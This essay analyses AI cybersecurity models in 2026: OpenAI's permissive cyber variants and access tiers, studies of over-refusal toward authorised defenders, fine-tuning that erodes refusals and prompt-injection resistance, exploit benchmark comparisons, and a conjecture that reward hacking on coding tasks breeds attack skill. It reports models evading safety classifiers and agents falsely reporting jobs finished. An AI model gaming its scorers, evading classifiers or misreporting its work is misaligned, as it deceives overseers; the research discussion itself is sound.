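OpenAI has moved this boundary in a series of models during 2026. In February it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies people's identity before giving them less restricted models. It followed this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes as a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 with a lower refusal boundary for legitimate security work and a new ability to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only the programme's highest tiers had access. OpenAI warned that it might restrict such models for customers whose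 use it can't see, such as those who reach them through another company's platform.

The training for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released as a limited preview in May, came closer to changing only the model's willingness to comply. OpenAI described the preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

OpenAI published sample answers showing how responses differ by level of access. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, either a filter is triggered or ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help, such as a version scanner and detection rules. A verified defender using the same model gets the demonstration. If the defender then asks to try it on a live server, GPT-5.5 refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the live target and tests it on a local copy.

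That last request contains no evidence that the user has permission to access the server. At least in the sample, the permissive model relies on OpenAI having checked the customer beforehand. Training a model to refuse less therefore shifts part of the decision from the model to the people who approve accounts.

In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level safeguards for security requests, and Daybreak Red gives them the models with special security training. To compare the tiers, OpenAI built an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model responds to requests about building exploit chains, bypassing authentication, gaining higher privileges and similar tasks.

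| Model and access | System-level safeguards | Trained to refuse less | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | No | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Lifted | No | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced | Yes | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced | Yes | 95.0% |

The top two rows compare the same model with and without the outside safeguards. Removing them raised the share of requests answered from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, so the model's own parameters are enough to produce almost all the refusals for these requests. The safeguards may well have caught many of the same requests when they were on. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of requests, but if there were 200, the difference would be a single answer.

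In ExploitGym, by contrast, GPT-5.5 was stopped mainly by OpenAI's filters. The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of request. ExploitGym is a contained exercise, while one of OpenAI's published samples asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused that request with and without the safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. A developer can't assume that what blocks a request, the model or the filters, is the same for every task.

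The 2 per cent figure also doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol treats security work in general, because the test consists of the requests most likely to be refused. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, and lists code review, malware analysis and incident response among its uses.

Further training moved the refusal boundary much further than lifting the safeguards did, but not exactly to where OpenAI wanted it. GPT-5.5-Cyber still turned down more than four in ten of these requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals. CyberMaterial reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber after the preview, and OpenAI doesn't say which version scored 57.3 per cent. If skill had stayed the same, the rise in the share of requests accepted, from 57.3 to 95.0 per cent, would have raised observed success by two thirds.

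The test counts responses without checking whether they are correct, so a model could complete 95 per cent of the requests and get most of them wrong. GPT-5.6-Cyber's training also aimed to improve its skill on some tasks, and the test can't measure whether it did. OpenAI doesn't report results for a matching set of requests that even a permissive model should refuse, so readers can't tell how often the model still refuses such requests.

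This figure is easy to confuse with a later one. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of its newer model GPT-6 Astra. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, a set of attacks on business software. "Completed" appears to mean that the attack worked. OpenAI did separate the two factors when it compared GPT-6 Cyber with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing.

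### A boundary that depends on the user

OpenAI's access tiers give the same request different answers depending on who sends it. A simple calculation shows why that can make sense. Let q be the probability that the person asking is an attacker, H the harm of helping an attacker, and B the benefit of helping a defender. Answering does more good than harm on average when

(1 − q) · B > q · H, or equivalently q < B/(B + H)

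If helping an attacker does 99 times as much harm as helping a legitimate user does good, the model should answer only when fewer than one in a hundred people who send the request are attackers. A request to explain an old flaw easily meets this threshold, while a request for a new exploit against a common server may not. Checking someone's identity lowers the estimated probability that they are an attacker, so a request that is too risky from a stranger can be acceptable from an approved security team.

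OpenAI's checks now include identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal statements by the customer. Since 1 September it has required individual members of Daybreak to use hardware security keys, because anyone who stole an account would gain its owner's permissions.

OpenAI applied the same logic in the opposite direction with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Earlier models needed a separate version, or a different set of filters, for each level of caution. Astra has at least two refusal boundaries in one set of parameters, and a signal about the user determines which one applies.

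For preference training, this means that the preferred answer depends on the signal as well as the prompt. Raters or a policy could favor a full answer to a question about a piece of malware when there is no flag, and a refusal when there is one. OpenAI doesn't say how it trained this, what gets a user flagged, or how often the flag is wrong. The error rate matters a lot to defenders, because someone who spends the day pasting malware into a chat may look riskier than a careful attacker who asks small, innocent-looking questions.

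Astra gets extra caution because it is the first of OpenAI's models to reach the level the company calls Critical. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't offer all of these abilities to everyone. In the calculation, a more capable model raises H, so the acceptable q falls.

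OpenAI also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If that is right, the two goals don't always conflict, and a model can improve at both by better judging which requests are harmless. But the claim covers all kinds of requests, and the overview gives no figures for security.

### The case for strictness and the defenders' complaint

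The main argument for a strict boundary is that a model can't verify what people tell it. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, and attackers will do so if it works. Refusing a defender wastes their time, but a successful attacker may damage thousands of uninvolved organisations. Models' security skills are also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models' score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. Skilled attackers can get more out of an existing model by giving it more computing time, so OpenAI argues that developers can't wait for a future threshold before adding safeguards.

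Developers aren't entirely free to choose, either. Platformer reports that the Trump administration made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing US models.

Defenders reply that refusals block their work too, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its security team wanted to use models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept stolen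 credentials from leaving the company.

Hugging Face doesn't say whether outside filters or the models' own refusals blocked the logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models the team tried, but doesn't say what blocked the logs either. If it was filters, access like Daybreak Blue's would have solved the problem, but if the models had learned to refuse such material, the team would have needed a differently trained model, which is what it used in the end.

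Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Partly because of this incident, more than 40 companies and organisations, led by Nvidia, formed an alliance to promote open security tools, though Platformer calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models. Some researchers say even Daybreak Blue's limits leave them behind attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch.

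The availability of open models weakens both the case for strict refusals and the complaint against them. The calculation counts only the extra harm and extra benefit compared with the next best model available. Access to an open model lowers H because attackers gain less from a hosted one, and lowers B because defenders lose less when the hosted one refuses. The argument for a strict boundary is therefore strongest for tasks that only the best closed models can do, and weakest for routine analysis, where defenders say they meet the most friction.

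### How often defenders are refused

The best measurement of false refusals comes from Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They analysed 2,390 prompts, all from authorised defenders, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

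Overall, the models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2 per cent. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 and Llama 6.6. The rates varied much more by task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's settings), 34.3 per cent about malware analysis and 18.9 per cent about incident response, but none about reading logs. These figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, which the researchers' software detected by matching phrases. Counting only flat refusals would give lower figures.

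Defenders' prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the rest. Campbell and colleagues call such words the dominant predictor of refusal. But most of the 291 refused prompts contained none of the listed words. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained any, and that fewer than 40 of those were refused.

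The researchers' follow-up suggests that refusals depend on more than vocabulary. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and measured how often a classifier ranked a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A classifier given only the listed words and any claims of authority scored 57 per cent, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 83. The models seem to have learned to avoid a range of meanings that includes much defensive work, as one would expect from preference training, in which a model generalises from examples of harmful requests to others that resemble them.

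The models refused more often when told about the competition. They refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that did not. People may mention their authority mainly when a request sounds dangerous, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the mention caused the refusals. But when the researchers removed the mention and kept the task, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, which suggests that the mention did cause some of them. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them. The 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authority and a listed word seems to be based on only about ten prompts.

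A person can rephrase a refused question, but an autonomous agent defending a network may stop, or report the job as finished when it isn't. Such agents usually have a standing instruction saying they have permission to analyse threats, and statements of that kind made refusals more common in this study. Campbell and colleagues recommend feeding wrongful refusals back into training, so that useful answers to defenders' questions become the preferred ones. They also want evaluators to report the rate of wrongful refusals alongside the rate of harmful compliance.

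### When further training weakens refusals

Later fine-tuning, even on benign security data, can weaken a model's refusals, though the direct evidence for benign data comes from subjects other than security. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless datasets of mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code.

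The main source on fine-tuning with security data is *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and answers, then tested them with 275 kinds of attack prompt and scored them from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Scores fell for every model in all ten categories. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection (instructions designed to override a model's own) dropped from 0.95 to 0.15.

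The dataset deliberately includes malicious material, so the experiment can't show what benign security data would do alone, and ElZemity and colleagues leave that question open. The test also covers more than refusals, since a model can lose points for spreading misinformation or leaking private data. The paper presents the result as a trade-off, because scores on the 10,000-question CyberMetric quiz rose by an average of 14 points. That gain is less certain, because one of the models started at 5 per cent, far below what guessing would give, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format.

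## How much of the skill comes from targeted cyber training

Developers who train a model further for security usually want it to be more skilled as well as to refuse less. It is hard to say how much skill this training adds. One of the strongest hacking models of 2026 came from Anthropic, which says it never set out to teach the model hacking, while OpenAI has deliberately trained a series of models for security work.

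### The by-product argument

Attack skill may simply come along with skill at programming. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Finding and exploiting flaws consists mostly of reading, running and debugging code.
2. General training on code, reasoning and long tasks makes a model better at all of these.
3. A model therefore gets better at attacking software whether or not anyone wants it to.

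Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic introduce Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model and write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for its security skills. They attribute those skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), calling the model "extremely autonomous" and saying that its reasoning gives it the skills of an advanced security researcher.

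Other evidence also fits the argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a leap in scores on many benchmarks, so security skill rose along with many other abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked cyber skill since 2023, found that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks. It called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

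Anthropic's claim, as Carlini and colleagues state it, is only that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to have these abilities. It may still have included some security exercises in a broad mix of coding tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, saying that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Nobody outside the company can check the training mix, and a developer has some reason to describe a dangerous skill as unplanned.

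The argument also holds only if weakness in the shared skills is what limits a model. Attackers do some things that ordinary programmers rarely do. After tracing a crash to its cause, a programmer fixes the bug, while an exploit writer still has to work out how to control the memory that the program has corrupted. If a model reads code well but fails at this later step, better code reading won't produce more exploits. The argument should therefore apply better to finding flaws than to exploiting them.

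Mythos Preview doesn't fit that prediction well, because its biggest advance was in developing exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this ability a step change over earlier models. They say Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete attack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. So either general training improves exploit writing more than one would expect, or Mythos Preview's training contained more security work than the phrase "not explicitly" suggests.

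### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model released in July, is a better test. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill it has at them likely comes from general improvement. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, SecurityWeek describes the model's weakness at exploits as a deliberate outcome, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

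Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, a stronger model that it withholds from general release. It switched off its system-level safeguards for the tests, four of which produced figures for all three models:

- Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test of finding and exploiting flaws without hints, this time with about 830 entry points in 228 projects.
- A Firefox test, in which the model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147. It has to pick a promising one and write an exploit. Control of a processor register earns half credit.
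- ExploitBench, with its 41 bugs in V8 and 16 steps from bug to takeover.
- Nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, a private test of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular.

The last column of the table below shows how far Opus 5 has moved from the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, towards that of Mythos 5. This share of the gap closed is (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8).

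| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, steps completed | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
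| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence for the by-product argument. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits where Opus 4.8 had produced 2, and Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train for any of them. Opus 4.8's score may be artificially low, though, because Anthropic had tried to reduce the cyber skill of Opus 4.7. If some of that reduction carried over to Opus 4.8, part of the rise is recovered skill.

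Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at producing crashes but tends to fall further behind on measures closer to a finished attack. In the Firefox test, it was less successful at turning partial control into a full exploit. Of the attempts in which Mythos 5 got at least partial control, 98 per cent ended in a full exploit, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 5 and 13 per cent for Opus 4.8.

Some of these numbers deserve less weight than others. Two equally good models that produced 17 full exploits between them on OSS-Fuzz would split them at least as unevenly as 4 and 13 about one time in 20. The near-tie at 79.4 and 80 per cent may partly be a ceiling, because Anthropic chose entry points with known crashing inputs and both models may have found nearly everything that is easy to find there. The Firefox test measures only what a model does with crashes it receives at the start, so it doesn't show, as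 Anthropic says it does, that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

Refusals can't explain much of the difference, even though Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. It got partial control in 218 of 250 Firefox attempts, which it would not have done if it were refusing the task. Anthropic also ran a version of ExploitBench that automatically prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and Opus 5's average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps.

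### Why exploits might lag behind

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 had security training. The gap in exploits between it and Opus 5 could appear without such training, so the gap alone doesn't show that Mythos 5 had it and Opus 5 didn't.

To finish an exploit, a model must get many steps right in a row. If it gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Models with p = 0.98 and p = 0.95 succeed 96 and 90 per cent of the time on a two-step task, but 67 and 36 per cent of the time on a twenty-step task. A small difference in general reliability, barely visible on short tasks, therefore looks like a special talent on long ones.

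Results from outside security are weak evidence that general ability doesn't explain the whole gap on exploits, because Opus 5 mostly doesn't trail Mythos 5 on other long, difficult programming tasks. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 5 made one piece of low-level code run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. On another hard task, it sped up the training of a language model by a factor of 14.2, compared with 8.4 for Mythos 5. It did worse at writing a compiler for a new language, passing 80.9 per cent of the complex tests against 85.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Models this close on general engineering might be expected to be closer on exploits too.

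These tests don't rule out model size as an explanation. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, but it charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 5 and charged $25 for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the Mythos models may be larger. A larger model may remember more of the rare details needed to write exploits, such as how a particular engine arranges its memory, even when a smaller model reasons about code just as well. In that case, the gap would come from general training at a larger scale.

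### Whole intrusions

An attacker may not need to write a new exploit to take over a company network. According to Anthropic's system card, AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

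The gap in exploit writing makes little difference on AISI's ranges because they contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, as many real networks do. An agent has to notice these weaknesses, keep track of what it has learned on each machine and use each foothold to reach the next. These skills are close to the general ones in the by-product argument. With only ten attempts, however, 8 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

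The models don't rank consistently on the harder ranges. On Doing Life, a network with basic defences such as antivirus on every machine, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. On Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is the only model that has finished that range, in 3 of 10 attempts, even though Mythos 5 is newer. Such differences probably reflect variation between individual runs and model versions more than security training.

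CyScenarioBench also tests multi-stage attacks, and Mythos 5 has a clear lead on it, with 47.0 per cent against Opus 5's 33.7. The defences may explain why this result differs from the one on AISI's ranges. CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to the attacker, while AISI's ranges recorded detections but nobody acted on them. Mythos 5 may be better at recovering when defences respond, although nine challenges are too few to be sure.

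### What security training added to OpenAI's models

OpenAI's security models allow a cleaner comparison because each has the same size and pretraining as the general model it starts from and differs only in its later training.

After the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI trained an updated version. It scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, up from 81.8, and 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, up from 25.95. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* attributes the lower scores to GPT-5.5, while CyberMaterial attributes them to the preview. GPT-5.5 and the preview belong to the same generation, and OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to refuse less, so either way the increase roughly measures the effect of security training.

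That effect was largest where Opus 5 was weakest. Scores rose by 3.8 points for reproducing known flaws and by 6.7 points on SEC-bench Pro, which tests discovery, but by 13.6 points for writing exploits. Refusals probably don't explain all of this. GPT-5.5 would have to refuse about a third of the exploit tasks for refusals alone to produce the difference, and GPT-5.4 declined only 36 of 898 when Wang and colleagues ran the same benchmark with the filters off.

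OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, starting from GPT-5.6 Sol, to develop exploits and find unknown flaws. OpenAI reports that the model had mixed results on severity and report writing. It also reports that the model beat Sol on ExploitGym but lost to it on ExploitBench, which leaves more protections on and gives the agent less information about the bug. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol performed best and used fewer tokens per task. With 600 turns, the gap narrowed.

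A limit on turns may penalise GPT-5.6-Cyber because it tends to reason at greater length than Sol. But length is probably not the only problem, because doubling the limit did not put GPT-5.6-Cyber ahead, even though it is better at ExploitGym. Its training probably taught it skills closer to ExploitGym's tasks than to exploit writing in general. OpenAI says the model improved over Sol on some specialised tasks it was directly trained for, but not enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

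OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. The model found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine, and more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that let a user gain higher privileges. OpenAI doesn't report a matching search with Sol, so we can't tell how many of these flaws the model needed the security training to find.

### A new generation against a security version

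GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym in OpenAI's November tests, compared with 32.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gave that model's score as 42.4 per cent.

GPT-6 Cyber therefore beats its predecessor by 16.4 points and its base model by only 6.1. The larger figure mixes two changes, a better base model and different security training. If s is Sol's score on the same test, it splits up as follows:

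48.5 − 32.1 = (42.4 − s) + [(48.5 − 42.4) − (32.1 − s)]

The term 42.4 − s is the gain from one general model to the next. The square bracket is the difference between what security training added to Astra and what it added to Sol. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for s, but GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym with a score of 32.1, so s must be lower than that. The gain between the general models is therefore more than 10.3 points, which is larger than the 6.1 points that security training added on top.

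Astra outscored GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model from the previous generation that OpenAI had trained for cyber work. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the specialised model's advantage lasted less than a month.

This calculation assumes that all the scores come from the same version of the test, which is doubtful. The updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent in an earlier run. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6-Cyber scored only 32.1 per cent in November. The test must have become harder at some point. OpenAI had introduced a new internal implementation by August, and Help Net Security describes the November test as an attack on a remote target. If Astra took an easier version in September, its score on the later one would be lower, and security training would have added more than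 6.1 points.

Refusals could also make the training look more effective than it was. If GPT-6 Cyber attempted every task and Astra refused one in eight at random, that alone would account for the difference between 48.5 and 42.4. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber leads on most tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, and The Vanguard USA also reports this. The claim is good evidence that the training added some skill, but it doesn't cover every task or include the size of the lead without refusals.

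Training for restraint may have the opposite effect. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. A model that leaves forbidden systems alone may succeed less often than a less careful one.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while Sol wrote working exploits for 166 with the same research harness. That is a 5.7-fold increase, but GPT-6 Cyber is a new security model and Sol is an old general one. Astra's result would have shown how much of the increase came from the newer model and how much from the security training.

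The benefit of security training may be clearer in attacks without source code. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of the flaws in such a test and outperformed general models including Astra. Attackers often have no source code, and ordinary programming gives a model little practice in working without it, so the by-product argument should be weaker for this task.

### Outside tests of general models

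The strongest evidence for general training comes from testers outside OpenAI, who compared Astra with Sol directly. The security company Irregular runs both models on systems such as phones, databases and hosted services with their normal defences in place. *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody plants the flaws and the models get no hints about where to look. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category. Astra solved 2.5 times as many challenges as Sol without a separate security version.

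AISI found a sharper change on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no planted route in. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The agents had to take control of the company's research systems, starting with network access but no passwords for the target's systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra.

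Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and no defenders were watching. These conditions don't explain why Sol failed, since it presumably faced the same network that both Astra models solved. The comparison between generations is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about real companies.

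OpenAI's risk ratings follow the same order, with a general model reaching Critical before any of the security versions did. In August, before it had finished assessing Astra, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model had made significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity together. By the time it published *Path to Astra*, it had rated the model Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had special training, had stayed one level below, and GPT-6 Cyber was not yet a product.

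This evidence supports the by-product argument only if Astra's general training really was general. Help Net Security calls both Astra models general-purpose, but that term describes their intended use, and a general-purpose model can still be trained on thousands of security exercises. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 is more useful here because it concerns the training itself.

### What general training already contains

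A developer who adds no security exercises still trains the model on security text. Suryanto and colleagues found far more of it in FineWeb than Cisco's team used to build a dedicated security model. A frontier model trained on most of the public web has therefore probably been trained on more security text than small models built specifically for security. "No targeted training" means that nobody selected the security material, even though the training data included it.

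Such text may also contain the answers to the tests. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so they could include public patches for some of the flaws in its tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt test may be harder for other reasons. Still, the drop could mean that some of what looks like general problem-solving is memory of published bugs, and a newer general model's training data can include more of them.

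Most of the comparisons between a general model and a security model also come from the company that built them, and small choices in the test setup can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's ranking on ExploitBench depends partly on whether the agent gets 300 turns or 600. Anthropic extended the same benchmark's time limit from 5 hours to 12. When Anthropic runs ExploitGym, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. In Wang and colleagues' runs, that requirement to use the intended flaw disqualified many of GPT-5.5's captured strings, so a lenient judge could raise a score substantially.

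A fair experiment would give two copies of one base model the same amount of further training, one on general programming tasks and the other on security tasks, and remove refusals from both before testing. Any difference in exploit writing would then come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI's closest published comparison is between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra, but the security model had additional training, so some of its gain may come from more practice of any kind.

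The evidence so far suggests that, at the frontier, general progress from one generation to the next has added more skill than a round of security training has added to a finished model. Security training has helped most with writing exploits. Smaller models have more to gain from it, because general training has left them with more to learn. Training on Zhuo and colleagues' simulated sessions let Qwen3-32B solve about 50% more challenges, while OpenAI's security training raised Astra's ExploitGym score by about a seventh, though the two tests aren't comparable in difficulty.

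### Could flawed exercises teach exploitation?

Coding practice may also lead to hacking skill through reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, as TritonRL's models did. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid proposes that Mythos Preview acquired its security skills this way. On this view, thousands of hours of reward hacking on coding tasks made the model good at adversarial reasoning in general, and Anthropic then used it on real software.

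The suggested mechanism comes from the persona selection model, a theory Anthropic published in February 2026. According to the theory, a model trained on a behaviour also infers what kind of character would behave that way, and becomes more like that character in other situations. A model rewarded for beating its scoring programs might therefore take on the character of someone who breaks systems.

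This is one writer's conjecture, and no published experiment has tested it on exploit writing. It is somewhat plausible because cheating a scorer and attacking a program both start with looking for something the designer failed to check. But most such cheats are simple, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and they give a model no practice in controlling corrupted memory. A change of character would probably affect what a model attempts more than what it is able to do.

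The little indirect evidence available doesn't support the hypothesis. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, yet the two models differ widely in exploit skill. OpenAI says it worked to reduce reward hacking in GPT-6 Cyber, which still writes exploits better than its predecessor. Neither finding rules out the hypothesis, because a model could learn skills by cheating during training and keep them after it stops cheating.

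A developer could test this hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, one with scoring programs that have known loopholes and one with those loopholes closed. If the first copy became better at exploits than the second while both improved equally at ordinary programming, that would support the hypothesis. In that case, closing loopholes in training exercises would reduce a model's attack skill as well as its cheating.

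## Filtering, unlearning and other attempts to keep the skill out

If general training makes a model better at attacking software, a developer can try to limit that skill in three ways. Data filtering removes security text from the corpus before pretraining. Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses knowledge it already has. Differential reduction tries to keep one skill low during training while others improve. All three aim to lower capability, whereas refusal training leaves the skill in place and changes which requests the model carries out.

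### Leaving the data out

The best controlled study of filtering is about biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same architecture, so differences in their knowledge should come from the filter.

To build the filter, the team had a language model list the technical terms in 24,453 biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strict version dropped every document containing two or more of those terms. That removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

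The filtered models scored at chance on questions about biological threats when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they also scored lower than the unfiltered model, though the best post-training method lowered those scores further. Their general knowledge, reading and common sense did not measurably decline. When the models were then trained on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, the filtered ones resisted learning it more than ten times as long as models with only post-training protection.

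The unfiltered model didn't know much. O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling up training once the model scored about 50 per cent on the standard biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. To correct for this, they discarded questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, but the experiment still removed only a modest amount of knowledge from a fairly weak model.

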